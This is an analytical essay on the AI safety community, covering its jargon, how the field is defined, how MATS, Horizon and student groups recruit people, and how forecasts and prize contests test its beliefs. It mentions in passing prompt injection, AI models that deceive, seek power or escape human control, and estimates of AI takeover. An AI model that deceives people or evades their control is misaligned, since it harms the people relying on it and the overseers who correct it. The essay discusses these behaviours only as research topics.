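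A person's **timelines** are their estimates of when AI will reach some level of ability, usually AGI. Saying "I have short timelines" can be enough to explain why someone left a degree or won't plan beyond 2030. The term doesn't specify the milestone, so two people who expect the same future may give dates years apart. It also makes AI progress sound like something people can only predict, although companies and governments can speed it up or slow it down. Interest in the subject varies even within the community. When the Alignment Forum asked 34 early users how often they wanted to see different kinds of post, they wanted new theoretical research at least every week or two, but ordinary AGI forecasting only about every three or four months.

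**P(doom)** is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Giving a number makes some disagreements obvious, such as when one person says 1% and another says 50%. But two people who both say 20% may have very different views. One may think that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 40% chance of causing extinction. The other may be certain that AGI will arrive and expect humanity to survive it, but with a 20% chance of permanently losing control of its future. The number also doesn't show whether the speaker assumes that governments will act, or whether they worked it out themselves or adopted it from people they respect.

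Forum posts often begin with an "epistemic status", a line saying how confident the writer is and why, such as "a weekend's thinking, and no expert has checked it". This lets writers share unfinished ideas without pretending to be certain, and helps readers decide how carefully to read. But writers can't warn readers about mistakes they haven't noticed. The line also tends to get lost when other people repeat the idea, because citations rarely include it.

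**Importance, tractability and neglectedness.** In the version of this test that 80,000 Hours popularised, each term is a ratio:

- Importance is the good done divided by the share of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the share of the problem solved divided by the percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources divided by the extra dollars spent.

The test rates a cause on its size, the prospects of progress and the amount of money already going to it. When someone multiplies the three ratings, the middle terms cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know. Two people who disagree about a cause can use the test to find out quickly which of the three they disagree about.

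The test also roughly quantifies Ahmed's point that AI safety is no longer neglected. In 2017, when the field spent about $9 million, another million would have increased its resources by 11%. Another million would add less than 0.06% to the roughly $1.8 billion that philanthropists may give in 2026. The two totals use different definitions, but neglectedness has fallen by a factor of around 200.

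The test leaves out who bears a harm and whether anyone has a duty to put it right. It also doesn't define where one problem ends and another begins, and that boundary affects how neglected a problem looks. If bias, surveillance and extinction all count as one problem called "AI safety", that problem already receives much more money than extinction does alone.

### Does the field follow its own definition?

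Harding and Kirk-Giannini start from the definition that a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI. They think many researchers would accept this if asked. But the concept people believe they are using can differ from the one that explains what they include. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice, researchers often treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal to AI safety, though all three clearly involve harm from AI.

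Harding and Kirk-Giannini's main evidence is how people describe the field. Wikipedia's article defines AI safety as preventing accidents, misuse and other harms, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. The Alignment Forum's administrators say they created it mainly because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, writes that "AGI safety" research is motivated by the possibility that AI will escape human control. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take him to mean the whole field. If he meant only one part of it, the quotation is not evidence of where people draw the field's boundary. The two philosophers selected these prominent texts, which show that the narrow usage exists but not how common it is.

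Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. That definition would exclude some of the community's founding work, such as Bostrom's philosophical argument that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to acquire resources.

They then argue that the field should adopt the simple definition, partly because it keeps related research together. Most technical work studies existing systems, and its methods apply to small harms as well as catastrophes. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained such material, so a field defined by catastrophe would separate two problems with the same cause.

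Harding and Kirk-Giannini also claim that the simple definition would lead to less harm. They compare a research community that ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent with one that considers only catastrophes. The broader community is almost guaranteed to do better, because it can choose any project the narrower one can, as well as others. But changing the definition wouldn't make people good at this ranking. Researchers may find it very hard to compare a biased hiring program with a small chance of extinction, and a group that specialises in one of them may make more progress. In response to a related worry, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that work on catastrophes would only have to compete on its merits, though they suspect it would not come out ahead.

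### Studies of larger collections of text

In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues tried to survey the whole alignment literature to help newcomers, because researchers shared ideas so quickly and in so many places that the field was hard to enter. They collected papers and forum posts and used software to group texts with similar content, without choosing the groups in advance. They found that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were emerging in parallel, each with its own prominent researchers, recurring topics and ways of communicating. They also trained a program to recognise alignment research, and it found relevant articles missing from their collection.

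The study predates ChatGPT, so it describes a much smaller field than today's. It suggests that writing on alignment is recognisable, but a program could probably learn to recognise cardiology papers too. Software that groups similar texts also can't easily detect whether two writers mean the same thing by "alignment".

Close reading is better suited to that question. Smart and colleagues, who used no automated methods, found that most of the papers they reviewed never defined values. This supports the complaint that "alignment" leaves its central question open. But they didn't ask whether researchers knew about this gap and had agreed to work around it.

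### A barrier or ordinary shorthand?

On a critical reading, the vocabulary keeps outsiders away and hides disagreement among members. LessWrong's guide warns newcomers that they may get downvotes for "ignoring expected knowledge", much of which comes from long series of essays by Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander. One person who became interested in alignment in late 2021 began with the first text on the AI Alignment Forum's reading list and found it a confusing introduction. Members who use "alignment" or "p(doom)" every day may also assume they agree because they have never had to spell out what they mean.

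On the other reading, every specialty has its own jargon and background reading. Doctors and lawyers also use terms that save them time and confuse outsiders, and newcomers to those professions have a lot to read. The EA Forum has a public wiki that explains many of its concepts. The term "sandwiching" also moved from a forum into published research with its meaning intact.

Researchers could test whether the shared vocabulary hides disagreement by asking members separately to define its terms. If the terms are ordinary shorthand, most members should give similar definitions, or at least know that others use the terms differently. If the terms hide disagreement, the definitions will vary more than members expect. Asking specialists in another field to define their own jargon would show how much variation is normal.

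Researchers could test whether the community's jargon excludes outsiders by rewriting forum posts in plain English, without changing the arguments, and asking members and outside machine-learning researchers to rate both versions. If outsiders understand the plain version better and members find it just as convincing, the jargon mostly saves time. If members find the plain version less convincing, the jargon also signals membership.

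Harding and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a field may exclude people if it requires them to present their work as a step towards controlling future AI systems. Two papers could report similar experiments on existing models while only one makes that connection. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the researchers who make it to be those who already think AI safety is about catastrophe, so the requirement would turn away useful work by everyone else. A funder could test this by sending reviewers the same proposal with and without a paragraph about future catastrophes and comparing the scores.

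## How are newcomers recruited and trained?

AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. A member of the community reached these figures by listing every organisation they could find and estimating how many people each one employed. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. Of the 69 technical organisations on the list, 13 started before 2020 and 30 have started since the end of 2022.

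The figures are rough. The list includes one research group twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A researcher at CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, objected that the list gave the centre 10 people when about 18 did technical safety work there. The list also leaves out academics who work on safety but don't belong to an organisation with that label. The reported growth in non-technical work, from 100 people to 500, is the least reliable figure. Organisations that already existed in 2022 account for about 290 of the 500, so unless their staff nearly tripled in three years, the earlier count must have missed many of the people working there.

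Many newcomers to AI safety join a student group or an online course, work through a reading list, get career advice, go to a conference and win a place on a research fellowship. Then they look for a job at an AI company, a non-profit or a government office. Some people skip most of these steps, since a company that needs an experienced machine-learning engineer has no reason to require them.

### Student groups and summer camps

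In the 18 months before July 2023, AI safety groups appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, according to Nitasha Tiku's *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), a *Washington Post* article reprinted in the *Anchorage Daily News*. Open Philanthropy paid many of the organisers. Its university fellowship offered undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for the group's expenses. Almost any student could attend an introductory meeting, so selection at this stage happened mainly when Open Philanthropy chose which organisers to fund.

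Gabriel Mukobi started the group at Stanford. He had cared most about farm animals and at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity, but he joined the effective altruism club and changed his mind as AI improved. His blog post announcing the group included a drawing of a tree, with a broad range of students as the soil and a "funnel" that drew the most promising up the trunk. To protect the group's reputation, he planned to avoid "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". About 100 students completed the group's introductory or intermediate discussions in the first year.

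Mukobi's recruiting email may only partly fit the gradual disclosure that Gleiberman describes. It left out effective altruism and longtermism, so students might not have known which movement the organisers came from. But it did say that failure could mean human extinction, so even students who came for the free bubble tea already knew the group's main claim.

Reading lists were similar across campuses. Groups could use a ready-made curriculum, AI Safety Fundamentals, which an OpenAI employee had developed, and members got free copies of *The Precipice*. Stanford's group stopped giving away *Superintelligence* after an old racist message by its author, Nick Bostrom, came to light. Paul Edwards, who helped teach a Stanford class on human extinction, liked how readable the community's writing was but worried that it bypassed academic experts. He said Stanford's computer science department would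 soon have its own alignment course, taught by a postdoctoral fellow.

Critics told Tiku that the movement drew attention away from existing harms such as racist algorithms. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that those harms deserved a robust response, but that others had given too little attention to the more speculative risks. Tiku also reports that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a talent pipeline, which is more than McAleese counts for all its AI safety grants since 2017. The pipeline Tiku describes includes think tanks and research funding, so only part of the money can have gone to recruiting students.

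Some recruits were still at school. 34th Street Magazine reports that the Atlas Fellowship, which Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund paid for, chose 100 people aged 13 to 19 from more than 4,000 applicants in 2022. They could win scholarships of up to $50,000. Evan Osgood, who later went to Penn, spent 12 days at its camp in Berkeley and left convinced that alignment was a serious problem. He also heard there that the world had only around 100 AI safety researchers. The community member's count puts technical researchers alone at about 300 in 2022, so either the camp used a much stricter definition or it made the field sound more neglected than it was.

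Another Atlas fellow, Samuel Ratnam, also attended Non-Trivial, a programme for high-school students with scholarships of $2,000 to $10,000. He said its worksheets felt as if they "indoctrinate you into an ideology", but he returned to help run it and now does alignment research. Crystal Lin, who had helped lead the effective altruism club at the University of Toronto, found the mentors from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) too eager to make converts. She quit because she disliked feeling "instrumental". A woman the magazine calls Alice reduced her contact with the movement after an Atlas instructor took her aside on the last night to debate whether biology explains why men do better at logical work. The article includes no reply from CEA or the funders.

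These four accounts can't show how common the experiences were, but they suggest that the programmes filter people by temperament as well as by opinion. Lin, for example, still found the ideas interesting when she left.

### Career advice and conferences

80,000 Hours is named after the number of hours in a working life (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). Its advice is free because donors, mainly Open Philanthropy, pay for it. Anyone can use the website and job board, but people have to apply for a call with an adviser.

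The advice can change what someone feels obliged to do. Hazem Hassan, who revived Penn's effective altruism club, had planned to become an entrepreneur and donate his income. He told 34th Street Magazine that if the risk from AI was as large and as near as it seemed, he had little excuse for any other career. Successful recruitment can also leave a club without leaders. When Hassan arrived at Penn, the club had no organisers because they had all graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety".

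Other organisations also advise people at this stage. MATS, a research fellowship, tells prospective applicants to share ideas on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, get help with a thesis topic from Effective Thesis, and ask one of several funders to pay for independent research. Applicants who follow this advice are already part of the community before a mentor reads their application.

Conferences and retreats introduce newcomers to people who can hire or fund them. CEA runs the movement's main conferences and selects attendees from applicants. The Global Challenges Project holds three-day workshops on existential risk and pays students' expenses. On its homepage, it tells them, "You're right to be skeptical of these claims." An organiser who helped MATS grow wrote that he would probably have struggled to make the necessary connections without a workshop in the winter of 2021–22. Equally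 able applicants who were not invited would have had a harder time.

### How a research fellowship chooses

MATS pairs each fellow with an experienced researcher for a project of about three months, mostly in Berkeley or London. In *Summer 2026*, MATS announces 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The hosts include research groups at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Philanthropic grants help pay for the programme. MATS offered its autumn 2026 fellows housing, meals, travel, $5,000 a month and another $8,000 a month for computing.

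In an unsigned analysis of its application data from May 2026, MATS reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer of 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers (*How many applicants made it to each stage?*). This one programme had about twice as many applicants as the whole field had workers a year earlier. Applications have risen unevenly. *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184, 878, 1,454, 1,296 and 2,210 for the last five cohorts (the last figure includes seven duplicates). About a quarter of the 2026 applicants had applied before, according to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, so adding up the cohorts would count many people more than once.

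The tables in this analysis are safer to use than its written conclusions. For example, it concludes that the share of applicants with doctorates shrank modestly, but in its table the share rises from 20% to 28% over four cohorts and then drops to 8% in the fifth. The percentages for the fifth cohort add up to only 75%.

Language models do much of the early selection, removing applicants who clearly fall below a minimum standard and scoring the rest. For experimental research, which attracts the most applicants, research skills count for 50% of the score, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%. The formula also multiplies the research part by 1, 0.85 or 0.6, depending on how close the applicant's experience is to the projects on offer. Someone with 80 out of 100 on every part gets 80 overall if their experience is directly relevant and 64 if it is distant. In the summer of 2026,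 804 people got past this stage. Mentors tested or interviewed many of them and ranked 189, who received an offer or a place on the waiting list.

These scores only weakly predict who will do well. MATS (2026) reports that in three earlier cohorts, information in applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test predicted who would get in but not how highly mentors would rate them. The weak prediction is partly unavoidable, because if only people with good scores get in, their scores won't differ much. It still means that MATS must have rejected many people who would have done as well as those it accepted.

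### Agreement and understanding

MATS also asks applicants to rank the risks from AI and scores how closely their answers match a reference ranking. In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants whose scores were in the top fifth, compared with 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Most of the gap arose before mentors saw the applications.

Agreeing with MATS about risk may have helped applicants get in, or those who knew the field well may have both written stronger applications and given the expected ranking. In either case, the applicants mentors wanted agreed with it more than the others did. Mentors later rate fellows on "mission alignment" as well as skill, according to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, so shared views also count during the programme.

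An agreement score can't show whether someone worked through the arguments or only learned the answer. A community member had raised this problem about recruiting in a forum post begun in December 2022. The member wrote that many organisers had no expertise in machine learning or AI safety, and that people in reading groups tended to defer to the discussion leader or the texts. Some skimmed the reading but still came away believing the conclusion. Organisers might also tell students that a certain share of researchers expected a catastrophe, without mentioning how widely experts disagreed.

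The member suggested reading the texts during meetings, asking someone to summarise the argument, and checking that participants could argue for and against it. The member also conceded that recruits might do useful work without knowing why AI is dangerous. Osgood, for example, now studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. His results could be useful even if everything he heard at the camp about superintelligence was wrong. Understanding the arguments matters much more for someone who chooses between research programmes or advises a minister.

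Members have also complained that the route favours researchers over people who start and run organisations. The organiser who helped MATS to grow argued that researchers get more status, higher pay and better access to offices and advisers, but admitted a conflict of interest as a founder. According to the organiser, potential founders therefore do research instead, and the field lacks organisations to employ the people it trains. The organiser added that the founders 80,000 Hours interviews on its podcast nearly always do research too.

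The scoring formula fits this complaint, since it gives soft skills only 15% of the weight. The results fit less well, since MATS claims that 10% of its alumni who finished before 2025 helped to found AI safety or security start-ups that are still active. One respondent to an alumni survey told MATS that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without the programme. MATS also introduced a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026.

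### What an entry rate shows

MATS reports that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety or security, more than 200 of them at organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, RAND and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also found that 61% of the scholars in an earlier cohort who stayed for an extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months.

These rates do not measure the programme's effect, because applicants had already chosen the subject. The effect is the difference between what fellows did and what they would have done without MATS. When MATS asked its scholars from the winter of 2023–24 what they might otherwise have done that winter, 24% mentioned doing alignment research alone and 13% doing it with a mentor. They could give several answers, so at most 37% would have been doing such research anyway. Suppose 100 people complete the programme and 80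 later work on AI safety. If, without MATS, 37 of the 100 would have stayed in the field and nobody else would have joined it, the programme added 43 people.

But the question covered only one winter. Another 13% of the scholars might have taken classes, and they could still have joined an AI company's safety team the next winter. The reported rate of 80% doesn't show how many scholars would have entered the field eventually without MATS. If 70 of every 100 would have, MATS added only 10.

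Comparing people who received offers with those on its waiting list would give a better estimate. In the summer of 2026, 126 people received offers and 63 narrowly missed out. If 80% of the people with offers and 60% of those on the waiting list were working on AI safety two years later, the difference of 20 percentage points would amount to about 25 of the 126 people. That estimate would probably still be too high, because mentors made offers to the people they preferred, who might have done better anyway. Admitting people from the waiting list later would also complicate the comparison.

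A programme can also change its fellows' careers without enlarging the field. If a company has one vacancy and hires a fellow instead of an equally good applicant, the number of safety researchers stays the same. The organiser who criticised the treatment of founders estimated that applications to MATS were growing by 80% a year, but the number of employed researchers by only 25%. If so, some of the fellows who get jobs are probably taking them from others who wanted the same work.

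Alumni think MATS helped them. One told MATS, "I am much more 'in the alignment world' than I would be" without it. The 123 alumni who answered a 2025 MATS survey most often credited it with improving their skills (32 people), strengthening their CVs (30), giving them professional connections (24) and providing a mentor's reference (21). Successful alumni were more likely to answer, and the analysis treats the results as an upper bound. Its breakdown of where alumni work is not very useful. In nearly every cohort, it puts more than 80% at AI safety organisations and at least two-thirds at leading AI companies, so the categories must overlap or contain a mistake.

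### Fellows in Congress

Some newcomers enter government through fellowships. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, places people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks for one or two years. Horizon's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026) describes an application process with written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Successful applicants choose which offices to approach. Horizon pays their salaries, and their host office directs their work. The effective altruism movement's opportunities board advertised the programme as *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, so some applicants presumably hear of it there.

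Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022. Three senators who led the Senate's work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a plan to license AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

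Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the congressional ethics office, thought paying through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide the source of the money.

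Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, send fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but didn't answer when asked how much of its money still came from there. Levine said the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and rejected the idea that it or its grantees were trying to make money. Several offices said senior staff supervised the fellows or that the senator made his own decisions.

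The denial about screening is hard to judge. Politico found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy listed the kinds of people the fellowship might take, including those who shared its interest in global catastrophes and the long-term effects of technology. Open Philanthropy also wrote that the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. The listing could reflect a preference for people who shared its interests, or it could just have been meant to encourage people who might otherwise not have applied. Comparing the views of successful and unsuccessful applicants would help to settle the question, as the risk-ranking scores do for MATS.

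Fortune (2023) repeated the story with the word "covertly", which is an overstatement, since Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. Skaggs's complaint is harder to dismiss, because an office may know that Horizon pays its fellow without knowing who funds Horizon. On the EA Forum, *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* said the article made the movement sound as if it were extending "shadowy tendrils" into government. One commenter still thought the funders' strategy of working inside AI companies deserved discussion.

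A later Washington Examiner report, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, counts nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones, and says Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Some fellows had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon told the newspaper that its donors and fellows spanned the ideological spectrum and that it took no policy positions.

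The Horizon Institute for Public Service said in an advertisement for its 2026 fellowship that all its alumni had gone on to full-time policy or public service jobs or to graduate programmes. This rate has the same weakness as MATS's, because most people who apply to spend a year or two in government probably want a career there already.

Levine and Zwetsloot both pointed out that other groups pay for fellows in Congress. One is TechCongress, which has placed 140 technology experts there, two-thirds of whom moved into public service or non-profits, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). Its founder copied the idea from a health foundation's programme for medical professionals. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, trains existing staff through a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.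 These precedents show that Horizon's arrangement is ordinary in Washington, but they don't resolve Stretton's objection, which would apply to any fellowship whose funder cares about the laws its fellows help to write.

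## How does the community decide which claims to believe?

When a congressional fellow tells a senator that AI could cause human extinction, nobody can test the claim by experiment. Members of the AI safety community instead rely on forecasts, essays that funders have awarded prizes, and research that authors often post online before peer review.

### Collecting and scoring forecasts

In a forecasting exercise, participants estimate the probability of an event and usually give a written reason. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022 with 169 participants. They included experts on AI, nuclear war and other possible causes of catastrophe, as well as "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions about the near future. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants went through four stages of discussion. The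 organisers wanted to reward them both for accurate forecasts and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

Once the outcome is known, anyone can score the forecasts. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 50% to an event that happened scores 0.25, and someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81. The method rewards honesty. For example, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 30% chance will score 0.21 on average by saying so, but 0.30 by saying 0%, if the 30% is right.

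The organisers also have to combine the answers. Suppose three people give 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is about 20% and the median is 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, converted back to a probability, is about 9%. The choice of method matters most when people disagree widely, as they do about catastrophe.

### The record so far

Outcomes are now known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to four results in AI. The first three are scores on standard tests for language models.

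| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so, but overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in all these cases, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

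The median forecast beat a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. But individuals didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend, and even the median didn't beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

The institute has since set up a panel of experts who will answer questions over three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A different selection of experts could therefore produce quite different results. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute describes how the panel answered one question again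 about a year later, so readers can see whether members changed their minds.

Some members of the community also check their predictions more often. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts for 2025 with what happened that year. The AI Futures Project, one of the three groups behind the analysis, is known for a scenario in which automated AI research leads to a surge in capabilities. The survey helps track whether events are following that scenario.

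### From benchmarks to extinction

This record doesn't show whose estimate of extinction risk to trust. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks. Predicting extinction also requires more than predicting a test score, which is mostly a matter of judging how fast models improve. A forecaster must also judge whether a capable system would seek power and whether people could stop it.

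For the same reason, people who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the danger. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, which is a reason to worry more. But someone who thinks advanced AI will be easy to control can accept that it will come sooner and still expect no catastrophe.

Waiting won't settle the disagreement either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put it at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Suppose an observer initially thinks each group is equally likely to be right. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, an outcome the sceptics gave a 99.88% chance and the concerned group gave 80%, the observer should raise the probability that the sceptics were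 right only from 50% to 56%. A catastrophe would be far more informative, but there might be no survivors to compare the forecasts.

The participants therefore looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. This provides a partial check on those estimates, because someone who says in advance that a certain result would raise their estimate has to explain why if the result occurs and the estimate doesn't change.

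All the concerned participants were experts in a relevant field, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. A sceptic can say that people who study existential risk often chose the subject because they already thought the risk was high. An expert can reply that superforecasters earned that title by forecasting questions that resolve quickly, and that they did worse on AI in the tournament. Both objections are reasonable, and recruiting more people from the same two groups would not resolve either one.

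### Prizes for changing a funder's mind

Two funders offered people money to show that the funders' forecasts were wrong. The FTX Future Fund's prizes, announced in September 2022, ranged from $15,000 to $1.5 million. Nick Beckstead, who announced them, wrote that the fund's interest in AI rested on difficult judgements that others had not scrutinised enough. He thought it really possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow". He gave his probabilities for three claims and offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved one of those probabilities to a set threshold.

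| Claim | Beckstead's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | none |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it leads to existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% | 35% |

These rules favoured people who thought the fund was too worried. To win $500,000 on the third claim, a sceptic had to cut the odds of catastrophe by a factor of 2.3, while a pessimist had to raise them by a factor of 3. The $1.5 million prize required a probability below 3% or above 75%, which meant cutting the odds by a factor of 5.7 or raising them by a factor of 17. The fund also offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on a question, which people who agreed with it could win, or for a standard critique.

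The fund judged the entries itself and planned to rely partly on people it trusted to decide which to take seriously. Beckstead expected a winning argument to attract a lot of positive attention first, which would have helped authors the community already knew. As a safeguard, superforecasters chosen by an outside company would review some of the entries and could trigger a prize of at least $200,000 for a major challenge that the fund had wrongly passed over. Beckstead recognised that entrants might doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. FTX went bankrupt before this could be tested, and Beckstead, who had left the fund, wrote that it was very unlikely to pay.

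Open Philanthropy (2023) ran a smaller successor contest, with $225,000 for six winners. Entrants addressed either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The judges were anonymous staff, whose own estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and about 5% to 50% on the second. Two-thirds of the marks were for changing a judge's beliefs and one-third for clarifying concepts.

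Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named the winners from 135 entries:

- **$50,000 each:** Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared a prize for arguing from interest rates that markets did not expect advanced AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outgrow its alignment.
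- **$37,500 each:** David Wheaton argued that AI systems are less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default. Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of an AI takeover from comparable classes of events.
- **$25,000 each:** Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe from an existential point of view. Alex Bates examined how uncertainty about each step in the argument for AI risk affects the conclusion.

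The contest did reward dissent about conclusions. In the forum discussion of the results, Schukraft said the winning entries were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were, as he would expect from a search for the best challenges. But he said the entries hadn't moved the judges' views "a ton". This is odd, because two-thirds of the marks were for moving those views. Perhaps even the best challenges were weak, or perhaps the judges gave high marks to clear arguments they didn't accept. Readers could tell which explanation was right if each judge had published a probability before and after reading the essays.

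Both contests asked for probabilities, so they rewarded entrants who accepted that way of reasoning. Beckstead also said he would find dissenting experts more persuasive if they seemed comfortable thinking in probabilities.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for the tournament, which it called the best recent challenge to its view of AI. It had not funded the tournament, but it disclosed that it had since recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research, so the prize went to a critic it already supported.

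### What readers catch

Most members of the community post their work rather than enter contests, and leave the checking to whoever reads it. At a machine-learning conference, a few referees read each paper and help decide whether to publish it. On a forum, the work is already public, and anyone may criticise it but no one is required to. A preprint may receive neither peer review nor forum criticism.

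Forum readers, for example, examined the statistical method in Bates's essay. One objected that the essay took the geometric mean of probabilities, then reread it, found that it had used the geometric mean of odds, and corrected his comment. Jaime Sevilla defended this way of averaging as the most accurate in practice, but thought the essay's real fault was treating people's answers about each step of the argument as independent.

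Suppose, for example, that an argument has two steps. One person gives each step 90%, for a total of 81%, and another gives each step 10%, for a total of 1%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 17%. If an analyst also combines each person's first answer with the other's second, this adds two totals of 9% and lowers the average to 13%, even though neither person has become less worried.

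Sevilla made this point the day after the announcement, when the essay had already won. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had published a rebuttal of the essay on interest rates when it first appeared, but the essay still won a first prize. He hadn't thought of entering the rebuttal in the contest, and other readers disagreed about whether he had refuted the essay. A forum can produce good objections quickly, but it has no way to record that an objection succeeded, so later readers have to work through the whole argument or rely on the prize.

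Correction works better when the authors are paying attention. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched its expert panel with a report in which it misinterpreted one of its own questions. It had asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, but it presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. These can differ, because an expert who is certain that progress will fall on the border between slow and moderate may expect the panel to split evenly without thinking that either outcome has a 50% chance. Readers noticed the error, and a commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising both the report and the post.

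### What referees let through

Referees also miss errors. An academic journal published the implausible figure of $211 million for one Berkeley centre, which a referee could have checked against public grant records.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined peer-reviewed work on a larger scale. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science, because they assumed that strict standards for inclusion would ensure careful argument. They found 188 different publications and kept the 81 that were mainly about existential risk from AI. At least two of the three researchers read each one, looking for assumptions it relied on without defending.

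Bareis and colleagues found that many papers defined dangerous AI by comparing it with people, and a considerable proportion assumed that it would be conscious, sentient or autonomous. One described machines that develop motives as they become aware of their own mortality. Dates and probabilities were very common, and Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers make speculation look objective and give its authors the status of experts. Almost no paper discussed the chips, investment and politics that AI depends on. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and declining research productivity make runaway growth in machine intelligence doubtful. Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures these papers describe are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise.

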